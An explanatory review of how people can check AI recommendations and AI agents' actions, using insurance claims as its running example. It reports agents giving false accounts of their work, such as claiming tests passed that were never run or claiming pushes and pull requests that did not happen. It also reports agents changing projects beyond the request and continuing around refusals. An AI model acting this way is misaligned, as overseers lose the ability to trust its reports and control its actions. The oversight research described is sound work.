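An *agent* is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools. The surrounding software, not the agent, records each action as it happens, and this record is called the *trace*. When the agent finishes, the reviewer typically gets a short message in which the agent describes its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the traces of 5,851 real coding sessions.

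On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to leave most things out, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But they left out so much that when a model given only the report tried to list the kinds of action in the trace, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be perfect. The amount left out also gave little indication of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code, since reports from sessions where this happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

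The researchers also asked whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. They reduced the plan, the trace and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then took the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the trace. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it once and edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and two match the trace, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

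Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the trace when the agent had kept to its plan and to lean towards the plan when it hadn't, so they were a worse guide to the trace when the plan and the trace differed most. Departing from the plan was not itself a fault, and it did not make developers more likely to correct the code later.

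A report can resemble the plan and still be right about the result, so these scores don't prove that agents misreport outcomes. The individual examples are more damaging:

- One agent reported "All tests pass." It had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.
- Another said it had pushed changes to the remote copy of the project. The trace contained no push.
- A third claimed to have created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code. It had only inspected an automated run and read some files.

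Some reports also described the agent's own work with false precision, giving exact counts, such as "modified 39 files", that nobody could confirm from the trace.

The study does not establish how common unsupported claims are. A model acting as judge marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but when the researchers coded 99 claims by hand, their agreement with the model was low (kappa 0.185). The model also accepted too many of those claims, 67% compared with 36% in the hand coding. The researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. All the sessions involved coding, and 83% came from one tool, Claude Code, so agents that process claims or handle correspondence may behave differently.

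### How often current models guess or slip

No single test covers all eight faults, but two recent ones measure some of them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know facts and recognise when they don't. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate. It measures how often, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

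*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, and how often it would be right on all sixteen tries if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

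The table combines their results, published in November 2026, with guessing rates from two Artificial Analysis articles. The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models date from 17 November, and the other four come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026).

| Model | Guessing rate | Right on one try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
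| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 94.1% | 76.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of the six models on easy questions, but also the most likely to guess when it lacked a fact. Which model makes fewer errors therefore depends on the questions, and a reviewer would do better to ask what kinds of errors a model makes.

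The five most consistent models in the full set of 18 answered an average of about 97% of questions correctly on one try and 85.8% correctly on all sixteen. If their errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been around 60%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. But the errors were hard to predict from a model's answers to similar questions. When one of the top twelve models failed anywhere in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on all six tries. So seeing a model settle three similar claims correctly gives a handler less assurance about the fourth than it seems to.

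Wrong answers often came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so a hedge can't be taken as evidence of an error.

### Why a test rate is not a job's error rate

The 59% in the table for GPT-6.2 Astra is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly, so the model was wrong on less than 59% of the whole test. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so it gave wrong answers to a little under 5% of all the questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that about 65% of its answers were right and 17% wrong. On this test, Claude Opus 5.5 therefore gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon,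 but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy when it updated its test in October. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it. Both choices make differences between models easier to see, but most of an insurer's claims may be routine, and the model's error rate on those could be much lower than on the test.

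It could also be higher, because *Humanity's First Exam* asks short questions with one correct answer, while a claim may involve forty pages of attachments and a recommendation that can fail any of six conditions. However, the models took that exam without search or other tools, whereas an insurer's model is given the policy. That should reduce guessing about clause 4.2, though the model could still misread the clause.

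The model's settings also change the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high effort, where the model reasons for longer. Handlers rarely know which setting their employer pays for.

Even if a model guessed at the same rate in real work as on the test, the number of faulty recommendations would depend on how often the work required facts the model lacks. Suppose it guesses wrongly 59% of the time when it lacks a fact. If one claim in 50 depends on such a fact, about 1.2% of claims will be wrong because of these guesses, compared with about 12% if one claim in five does.

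## How to check a single recommendation

The handler has a few minutes to check a single claim, whatever the insurer knows about its model's error rate. Whether the handler looks at the evidence before or after the model's answer affects what they find.

### Three ways of reviewing

The most thorough way is for the handler to read the claim form, the hospital letter and the policy, decide what to pay, and only then compare that decision with the recommendation. The handler can instead start from the recommendation and check each statement against its source. The quickest way is to read the recommendation and approve it unless something looks wrong. The table uses invented times for a queue of forty claims.

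| Way of reviewing | Time for forty claims | What it tends to catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the case, then compare | 10 hours, at 15 minutes each | Omissions and wrong sums, as well as false statements | Mistakes the handler makes too |
| Search the draft for errors | 3 hours 20 minutes, at 5 minutes each | Invented facts and misread sources | Whatever the draft leaves out |
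| Read and approve | 13 minutes, at 20 seconds each | Absurdities, such as a payment of £120,000 | Almost anything plausible |

A handler who works the case before reading the summary can spot omissions. But this repeats the work the insurer bought the model to avoid, and nobody could do it for all forty claims in a day.

Even specialists can easily fall into the habit of just reading a recommendation and approving it. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) asked software engineers about work they had done with a coding agent. In their answers, the engineers focused on the "happy path", the route a program takes when nothing goes wrong, and seldom analysed or evaluated what the agent had produced.

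All three ways of checking end with the same click, so if the insurer's software stores only the handler's name, the decision and when it was made, a fifteen-minute check and a twenty-second glance leave identical records. Recording the time spent on each claim helps less than it seems to, because a claim left open during a phone call looks like a careful review. A manager would learn more from a short note of the fact that settled the decision.

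### Judging before seeing the advice

The main argument for deciding a case before seeing the AI's recommendation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) links the practice to this bias. Researchers call the practice a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people stop and think before they can go on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

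Later researchers usually cite an experiment that predates today's chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. They analysed results from 199 participants. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making a choice they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking to see it. Another group had no AI.

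When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those given a forcing step and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, however, participants were right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so they seem to have offset the gain by following fewer of the sound suggestions. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an insurer that loses thirty times as much from a wrong approval as from a wrong rejection.

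The experiment is weaker evidence that judging first in particular helps. Results did not differ significantly between participants who chose first and those who had to wait or click, so any interruption may have been enough. Participants also did best on wrong suggestions in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which suggests that reviewers who choose their own method might avoid the one that works. The gain in choosing both the right ingredient to remove and its replacement was significant only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

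Tests with language models have produced mixed results. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. Participants invited to answer before consulting ChatGPT got 66.7% of their final answers right, compared with 48.8% for those who had ChatGPT from the start and 33.0% for those without it. The first group had scored 38.5% unaided, so consulting ChatGPT raised their score by about 28 percentage points. They also clicked on ChatGPT's prepared prompts about twice as often. But because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, the experiment shows only that people made more use of good advice, not whether they would have caught bad advice. Insurance handlers also have little need for encouragement to consult a recommendation, since their screens display it automatically.

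*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested how people use advice that is sometimes wrong. In the study, 400 people answered hard questions, saw advice from the model GPT-4o, and answered again. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, where the advice was right half the time, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, so they gained only about two-fifths of the possible improvement. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the study can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that people who already have an answer still face a difficult choice when the model disagrees.

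Bo and colleagues also tried three changes to the advice, including a warning to verify it. The changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but tended to reduce reliance on right advice too. A version that gave the reasoning without the final answer helped people stick to their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer.

A forcing step can also come after the reviewer has seen the draft. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants first rated how ready the output was. Some then identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group the most, but neither differed significantly from the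 control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question at all (an odds ratio of 0.45). Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so reviewers' opinions of how useful a question is are poor evidence that it catches errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants, in a setting closer to professional work, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

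Judging the case before seeing the model's answer therefore seems worth trying when a wrong approval would have serious consequences and the case is short enough to work through. Reviewers should write down their own answer first, because otherwise they can easily misremember having agreed with the model all along. The evidence doesn't support relying on this habit alone, and reviewers need a quicker method for longer cases.

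### A checking procedure worked on one claim

A handler can save time by independently establishing only the points the decision depends on. The order of the steps below is based on reasoning about how recommendations fail, not on a trial of the whole procedure.

Suppose the customer bought her policy on 20 April and cancelled her holiday when her father went into hospital on 8 June. The model's summary gives 3 June as the date doctors diagnosed his heart condition. It quotes clause 4.2, which covers cancellation when a close relative falls seriously ill, and recommends "pay £1,200 and close". One date is wrong and the summary omits an exclusion, but nothing on the screen looks odd.

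1. Restate the request. The customer wants the cost of her holiday back, and the insurer asked the model whether the policy covers it and for how much. A payment would answer that request, so the recommendation is at least addressing the right question.

2. Separate the facts, the rule and the action. The facts are the illness, its dates and the cost of the holiday. The rule is clause 4.2, and the action is to pay and close. The handler then picks out the *decisive* facts, those that would change the action if they were different. The date the illness began might be decisive, while the name of the ward is not.

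3. Trace the decisive facts to the original record. The hospital letter gives the date of diagnosis as 06/03. The hospital is in Leeds, so this means 6 March, and the model has read it the American way. The error looks harmless at this stage, because the quotation from clause 4.2 doesn't mention when an illness has to begin.

4. Recompute the numbers. The invoices are for £740 of flights and £460 of hotel bookings, which do add up to £1,200. That confirms the cost but not that the insurer owes it.

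5. Read the cited rule, in the version the customer bought. The model quoted clause 4.2 accurately but left out its opening words, "subject to the exclusions in section 7". Section 7 excludes any illness diagnosed before the customer bought the policy, unless the insurer agreed in writing to cover it. The father's diagnosis came six weeks before she bought hers.

6. Ask what is missing. The handler knows that a claim like this also needs a search for airline refunds and earlier claims, and finds neither. There is no written agreement to cover the heart condition. But a note on the file says that the customer phoned about her father's health before buying, and doesn't record what the insurer told her.

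7. Consider the consequence if the decision is wrong. A wrong payment costs the insurer £1,200. A wrong refusal costs the customer the same amount, which she may find much harder to bear, and the insurer may have broken a promise to her.

8. Approve, change, reject or refer. The handler can't approve the payment, and has no reason to think that a smaller sum would be right. Refusing the claim would be premature while the phone call is unexplained, so the handler stops the payment and refers the claim to a colleague who can retrieve the recording.

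The wrong date and the missing exclusion made each other harder to notice. A handler who knew about section 7 but trusted the summary would have thought the illness began after the customer bought the policy. A handler who corrected the date but read only the quoted part of clause 4.2 would have seen no reason to stop the payment. Checking every sentence of the draft would have revealed only the wrong date, but working the case from the full policy would probably have revealed both errors.

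Eight steps are too many for a £30 claim. A handler who is short of time should cut back on tracing facts before skipping any steps, because the exclusion was missing from the summary and tracing the summary's facts would not have revealed it.

### How the steps differ between occupations

*Checking AI Output*, a guide to using AI in research, suggests directly verifying the 20–30% of a literature review's citations that support its core argument and spot-checking the rest. For grant applications, it says the applicant should read the current announcement every time and never rely on a model's account of it, because funders change their requirements between rounds. It recommends that peer reviewers read the manuscript and write down a preliminary assessment before using AI, because the journal wants their own judgement.

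A lawyer preparing a court filing has less room to check only a sample of the citations, because judges have punished lawyers for citing invented cases. Finding a case in a database shows only that it exists. The lawyer must also read the cited passage, confirm that it supports the argument, and check whether a later court has overruled the case.

When a doctor checks a draft prescription, the patient's chart may itself be wrong. It might list a drug the patient stopped taking last year or omit one bought without a prescription. The doctor may therefore need to ask the patient which drugs they take, and to recalculate the dose from the patient's current weight and kidney function.

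Security analysts may have to consider the consequences of a recommendation before checking the evidence for it. For example, a model might recommend disconnecting a laptop from the network because of a suspicious login. If an unnecessary disconnection costs £100 in lost work and leaving an intruder connected costs £10,000, then by the threshold formula the analyst should disconnect the laptop unless the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 99%. The analyst can then read the login records and reconnect the laptop if the alarm was false. If the model recommended disconnecting a hospital's prescription server, the analyst would need to check the evidence first, because disconnecting the server could itself do serious harm.

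### A second model as checker

Ordinary software can do some of the checking without another model to judge the output. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system for experts who write reports on damaged medical devices. It uses fixed rules to compare structured details (dates, identifiers and numbers) in the model's draft with the source, so it can accept 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flag a different one. For free text, where wording varies too much for such rules, it measures how close each statement is in meaning to the source. In the paper's evaluation, it detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements.

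HAIMEDA also applies rules before the model writes anything. For example, if the input contains a safety-critical term, the file must include the type of failure and a risk category. An insurer could require a date of diagnosis and a decision on section 7 for every claim involving illness. That rule would have caught the omission in the worked case, though a rule can only catch omissions that somebody has foreseen.

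A second model can look for weak reasoning, suggest exclusions that might apply, or argue against the first model's recommendation. *Checking AI Output* advises using a different model or a fresh session of the same one, and investigating any disagreement. Agreement adds only modest confidence and doesn't replace checking the source.

A second model can miss faults in a recommendation because it can make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommendations are faulty and the second model catches 70% of faults. If it is equally likely to catch each one, 12 get through. But if 20 of the faults are misreadings that both models make, such as taking 06/03 for 3 June, the second model misses all 20 and catches 70% of the rest, so 26 get through. Sigloch and Benzmüller similarly argue that when a model checks its own work, the check inherits the biases that produced the error.

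Showing the checker an earlier verdict makes its own verdict less reliable. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight models random scores presented as genuine earlier evaluations, and seven of the models moved their own scores towards the random ones. In a separate test of right-or-wrong verdicts, seeing a wrong earlier answer lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. The researchers tried warning the model and asking it to reason step by step in only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect. The effect was weaker and less consistent for code review than for the other tasks.

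Even the leading models can fall short of a competent colleague, which is a reason not to treat a second model's approval as equal to a colleague's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

Some errors also lie outside the material a checker receives. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that saw only the report could confirm the percentage and still miss the mistake in the experiment's settings.

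A second model is therefore likely to help most when the handler gives it the original documents and a narrow question, but not the first model's recommendation. Asking it which exclusions could apply to a parent's illness might well have led the handler to section 7. The second model could still have read 06/03 as 3 June, so the handler would need to open the hospital letter anyway.

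## Approving the actions of an AI agent

In the worked claim, the handler judged one recommendation, and no money moved until the handler decided. An agent proposes a series of actions and carries out each one as soon as someone allows it. If the insurer let its model open files, write to customers and make payments, one claim might involve thirty actions, and the handler couldn't put each of them through an eight-step check.

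### What an approval prompt shows

An *approval prompt* is a message in which an agent asks a person to allow its next action. The agent pauses until the person responds. The person can usually allow the action once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse. Many tools also have a setting that allows every action without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked about that kind of editing command in future. The prompt didn't state that the script would change one word in one file, so the user had to work this out from the code.

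An approval prompt usually describes the next action and little else. The reviewer may have to open the trace separately to see the earlier actions.

### Four moments of oversight

Approval prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of supervision, which take place at different times. The table applies them to an invented AI agent that handles claims.

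| Moment | What the handler might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Bar the agent from paying more than £500 or opening other customers' files | Somebody has to foresee the problem |
| Joint planning | Read the agent's plan and add a search for airline refunds | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Watching the run | Answer prompts, follow the log and stop the agent if it goes wrong | It takes constant attention |
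| Reviewing the result | Check the letter, the payment and the trace | Some actions are already beyond recall |

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already broken the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through also tended to fail. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

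How strictly developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One who worked on serious software said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would rely on. Reviewing was slow, partly because developers understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and partly because each fix could alter other parts of the code, so they had to read it all again.

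Reviewers saved time with four shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The first two are less reliable than they seem, because agents can depart from their plans and, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, can report passing tests that they never ran. With the last shortcut, reviewers trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it.

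Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a wider group. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance, and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. The first figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that developers rarely watch their agents, because respondents could choose several answers and someone who stops an agent once a week could truthfully choose that one.

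### What developers weigh before allowing an action

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the respondents about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look at only one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). As with other self-reports of checking, respondents may well read less than they say.

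Scrutiny rises with risk and surprise. About three-quarters (76.6%) check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when the request is unexpected. The kind of access also affects their answer:

| Response | Requests that prompt it, with the share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access (98.1%); work in an isolated environment (82.2%); access with clear bounds (81.3%) |
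| Less likely to allow | Deleting files (69.2%); an action that doesn't fit the task (67.3%) |
| Would never allow | Sensitive data (61.7%); email or other personal information (58.9%); full administrator access (56.1%) |

Developers mostly judge an action by whether it is within the request and whether they could tolerate the result if it went wrong. They are right to care whether they can undo an action, but reading is not always as safe as one might infer from the 98.1% figure. If an agent reads a password and passes it on, nobody can undo the disclosure. It is more useful to ask what the agent will read and where that information could go next than to ask whether the action is read-only.

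An agent's permission to use a folder doesn't determine what it should do there. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee hadn't requested.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee refused several requests while fixing a fault with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An agent that finds another way may be doing what the user wants, for example by finishing the task without a confidential file. But a handler who refuses "email the hospital" may mean "don't contact the hospital at all", and an agent that then drafts a message through the hospital's website has misunderstood the refusal. A reviewer can reduce this risk by stating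 what the refusal covers.

### A harmless-looking step that breaks the instruction

Even a careful reader can't judge some actions from the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles suppliers' invoices. Its user has told it that the outside auditor should get "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

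Suppose an agent asks to email an auditor a file containing detailed rows that the user wanted to withhold. The user has allowed the agent to send email and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who checks only these details will find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the reviewer must connect the request with the user's original instruction and the earlier step that filled the file.

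Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* violation is visible in the action itself, such as an email to someone the user has ruled out. Highlighting the recipient's name helps with a local violation but not with the invoices, where the recipient is correct.

The simplest check for office staff would be to open an attachment before the agent sends it. That works for a single file, but checking is harder when the agent has merged several files or changed who can see a shared folder. The reviewer then needs a history of the agent's actions, and the system's designers have to decide how to show it.

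### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four screens. After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions (960 in all), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps each.

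The screens gave increasing amounts of help. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The last arranged the same facts as the log around a statement of what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the approved auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction.

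| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plain prompt. Organizing the same facts by consequence was associated with a further fall of 8.3 points, from 39 out of 120 to 29 out of 120.

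That last step is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the statement lowered the approval rate for unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the statement saved time compared with the log is a little stronger, since the interval for the saving, 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, just excludes zero.

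Legitimate approvals also fell, so people may have become slightly more suspicious of all requests. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table still hold. Replacing the plain prompt with the statement of consequences would stop about six more unsafe actions and block about 57 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about nine times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. This seems likely for leaked invoices but not for a badly named file.

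The experiment's rates probably wouldn't hold in practice. Half the requests were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month has less reason to stay alert. The volunteers also had nothing at stake.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the one-sentence statement. The groups are too small to prove that the statement makes no difference in such cases, but a sentence about the final file may leave out too much of how the agent made it.

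The participants also saw only correct statements. In real use, software would have to work out the consequences from a record of the agent's actions. The researchers tested such a monitor separately on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When part of the record was missing, the share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statement might not look further when it is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether reviewers notice when the statement is wrong.

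### Reading the trace afterwards

A reviewer can also let the agent finish and then read the trace of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

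In the first study, participants ran the agent on set tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive. One decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

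The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a checklist listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, nearly nine minutes on average compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

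In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35 right judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%). The detailed results imply that both extra right judgements were about correct answers. With each display, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers.

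The new display had a clearer effect on confidence than on the catch rate. When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display. When they did find an error, they found it faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. All these differences are imprecise because there were so few participants, but a display that makes people more confident in their mistakes without helping them catch more errors is a weak safeguard.

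The ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. In the invoice experiment, the statement of consequences came from a record of what the agent had done and left the verdict to the reviewer. That may be why it looked more promising, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

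### Rules written in advance

If prompts and traces are tiring to read, settling some decisions beforehand seems sensible. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

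One group of 34 approved or refused each action themselves. For another 44, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to them, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% for those who decided every action and 53.9% for those with the automatic reviewer. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) below those who decided every action and 14.5 points below those with the automatic reviewer. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

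Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Users approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. When asked about reading private messages, 17 of 23 people agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided everything.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because people who would have refused could choose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. But this can't explain the overall gap, which counts everyone, including those whose "never" rules blocked an action. Tiredness doesn't easily explain it either, since the rule-writers saw about 11 prompts on average and the more protective group saw 18. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already taken a precaution. The experiment can't confirm this, and people in all three groups felt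 highly in control.

Rules can still be useful. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both excessive actions of that kind without blocking any necessary ones, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it. For spending, a "never" rule would have stopped the airport ride the user had requested, so a workable rule needs more detail, such as a limit on the amount or a list of payees. A claims team could write a rule that bars any payment to an account not named on the claim. The team would have to keep that rule at "never" and not change it to "ask" just to avoid an argument about exceptions.

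### Approval fatigue

Prompts also become less effective with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 93% if that share of the requests were sound. The figure doesn't show how many of the accepted requests were unsound, which is what matters.

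Better evidence comes from cases where something went wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both.

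Approval prompts are both hard to judge and frequent, and each problem makes the other worse. A prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user can't tell what the code will do without opening the file, and the next prompt arrives moments later. After enough prompts that take effort to understand and turn out to be harmless, switching them off begins to seem reasonable. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." A third of their survey respondents admitted that they had become less careful about requests over time.

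Reviewing every request properly takes a long time. If an agent asked for approval 200 times in a session, answering would take about 54 minutes at the 16 seconds that volunteers took with the plain prompt in the invoice experiment. With the statement of consequences, which helped the volunteers more, it would take about an hour and 50 minutes. Few people would use an agent that took up this much of their time, so more informative prompts won't solve the problem of fatigue unless there are also fewer of them.

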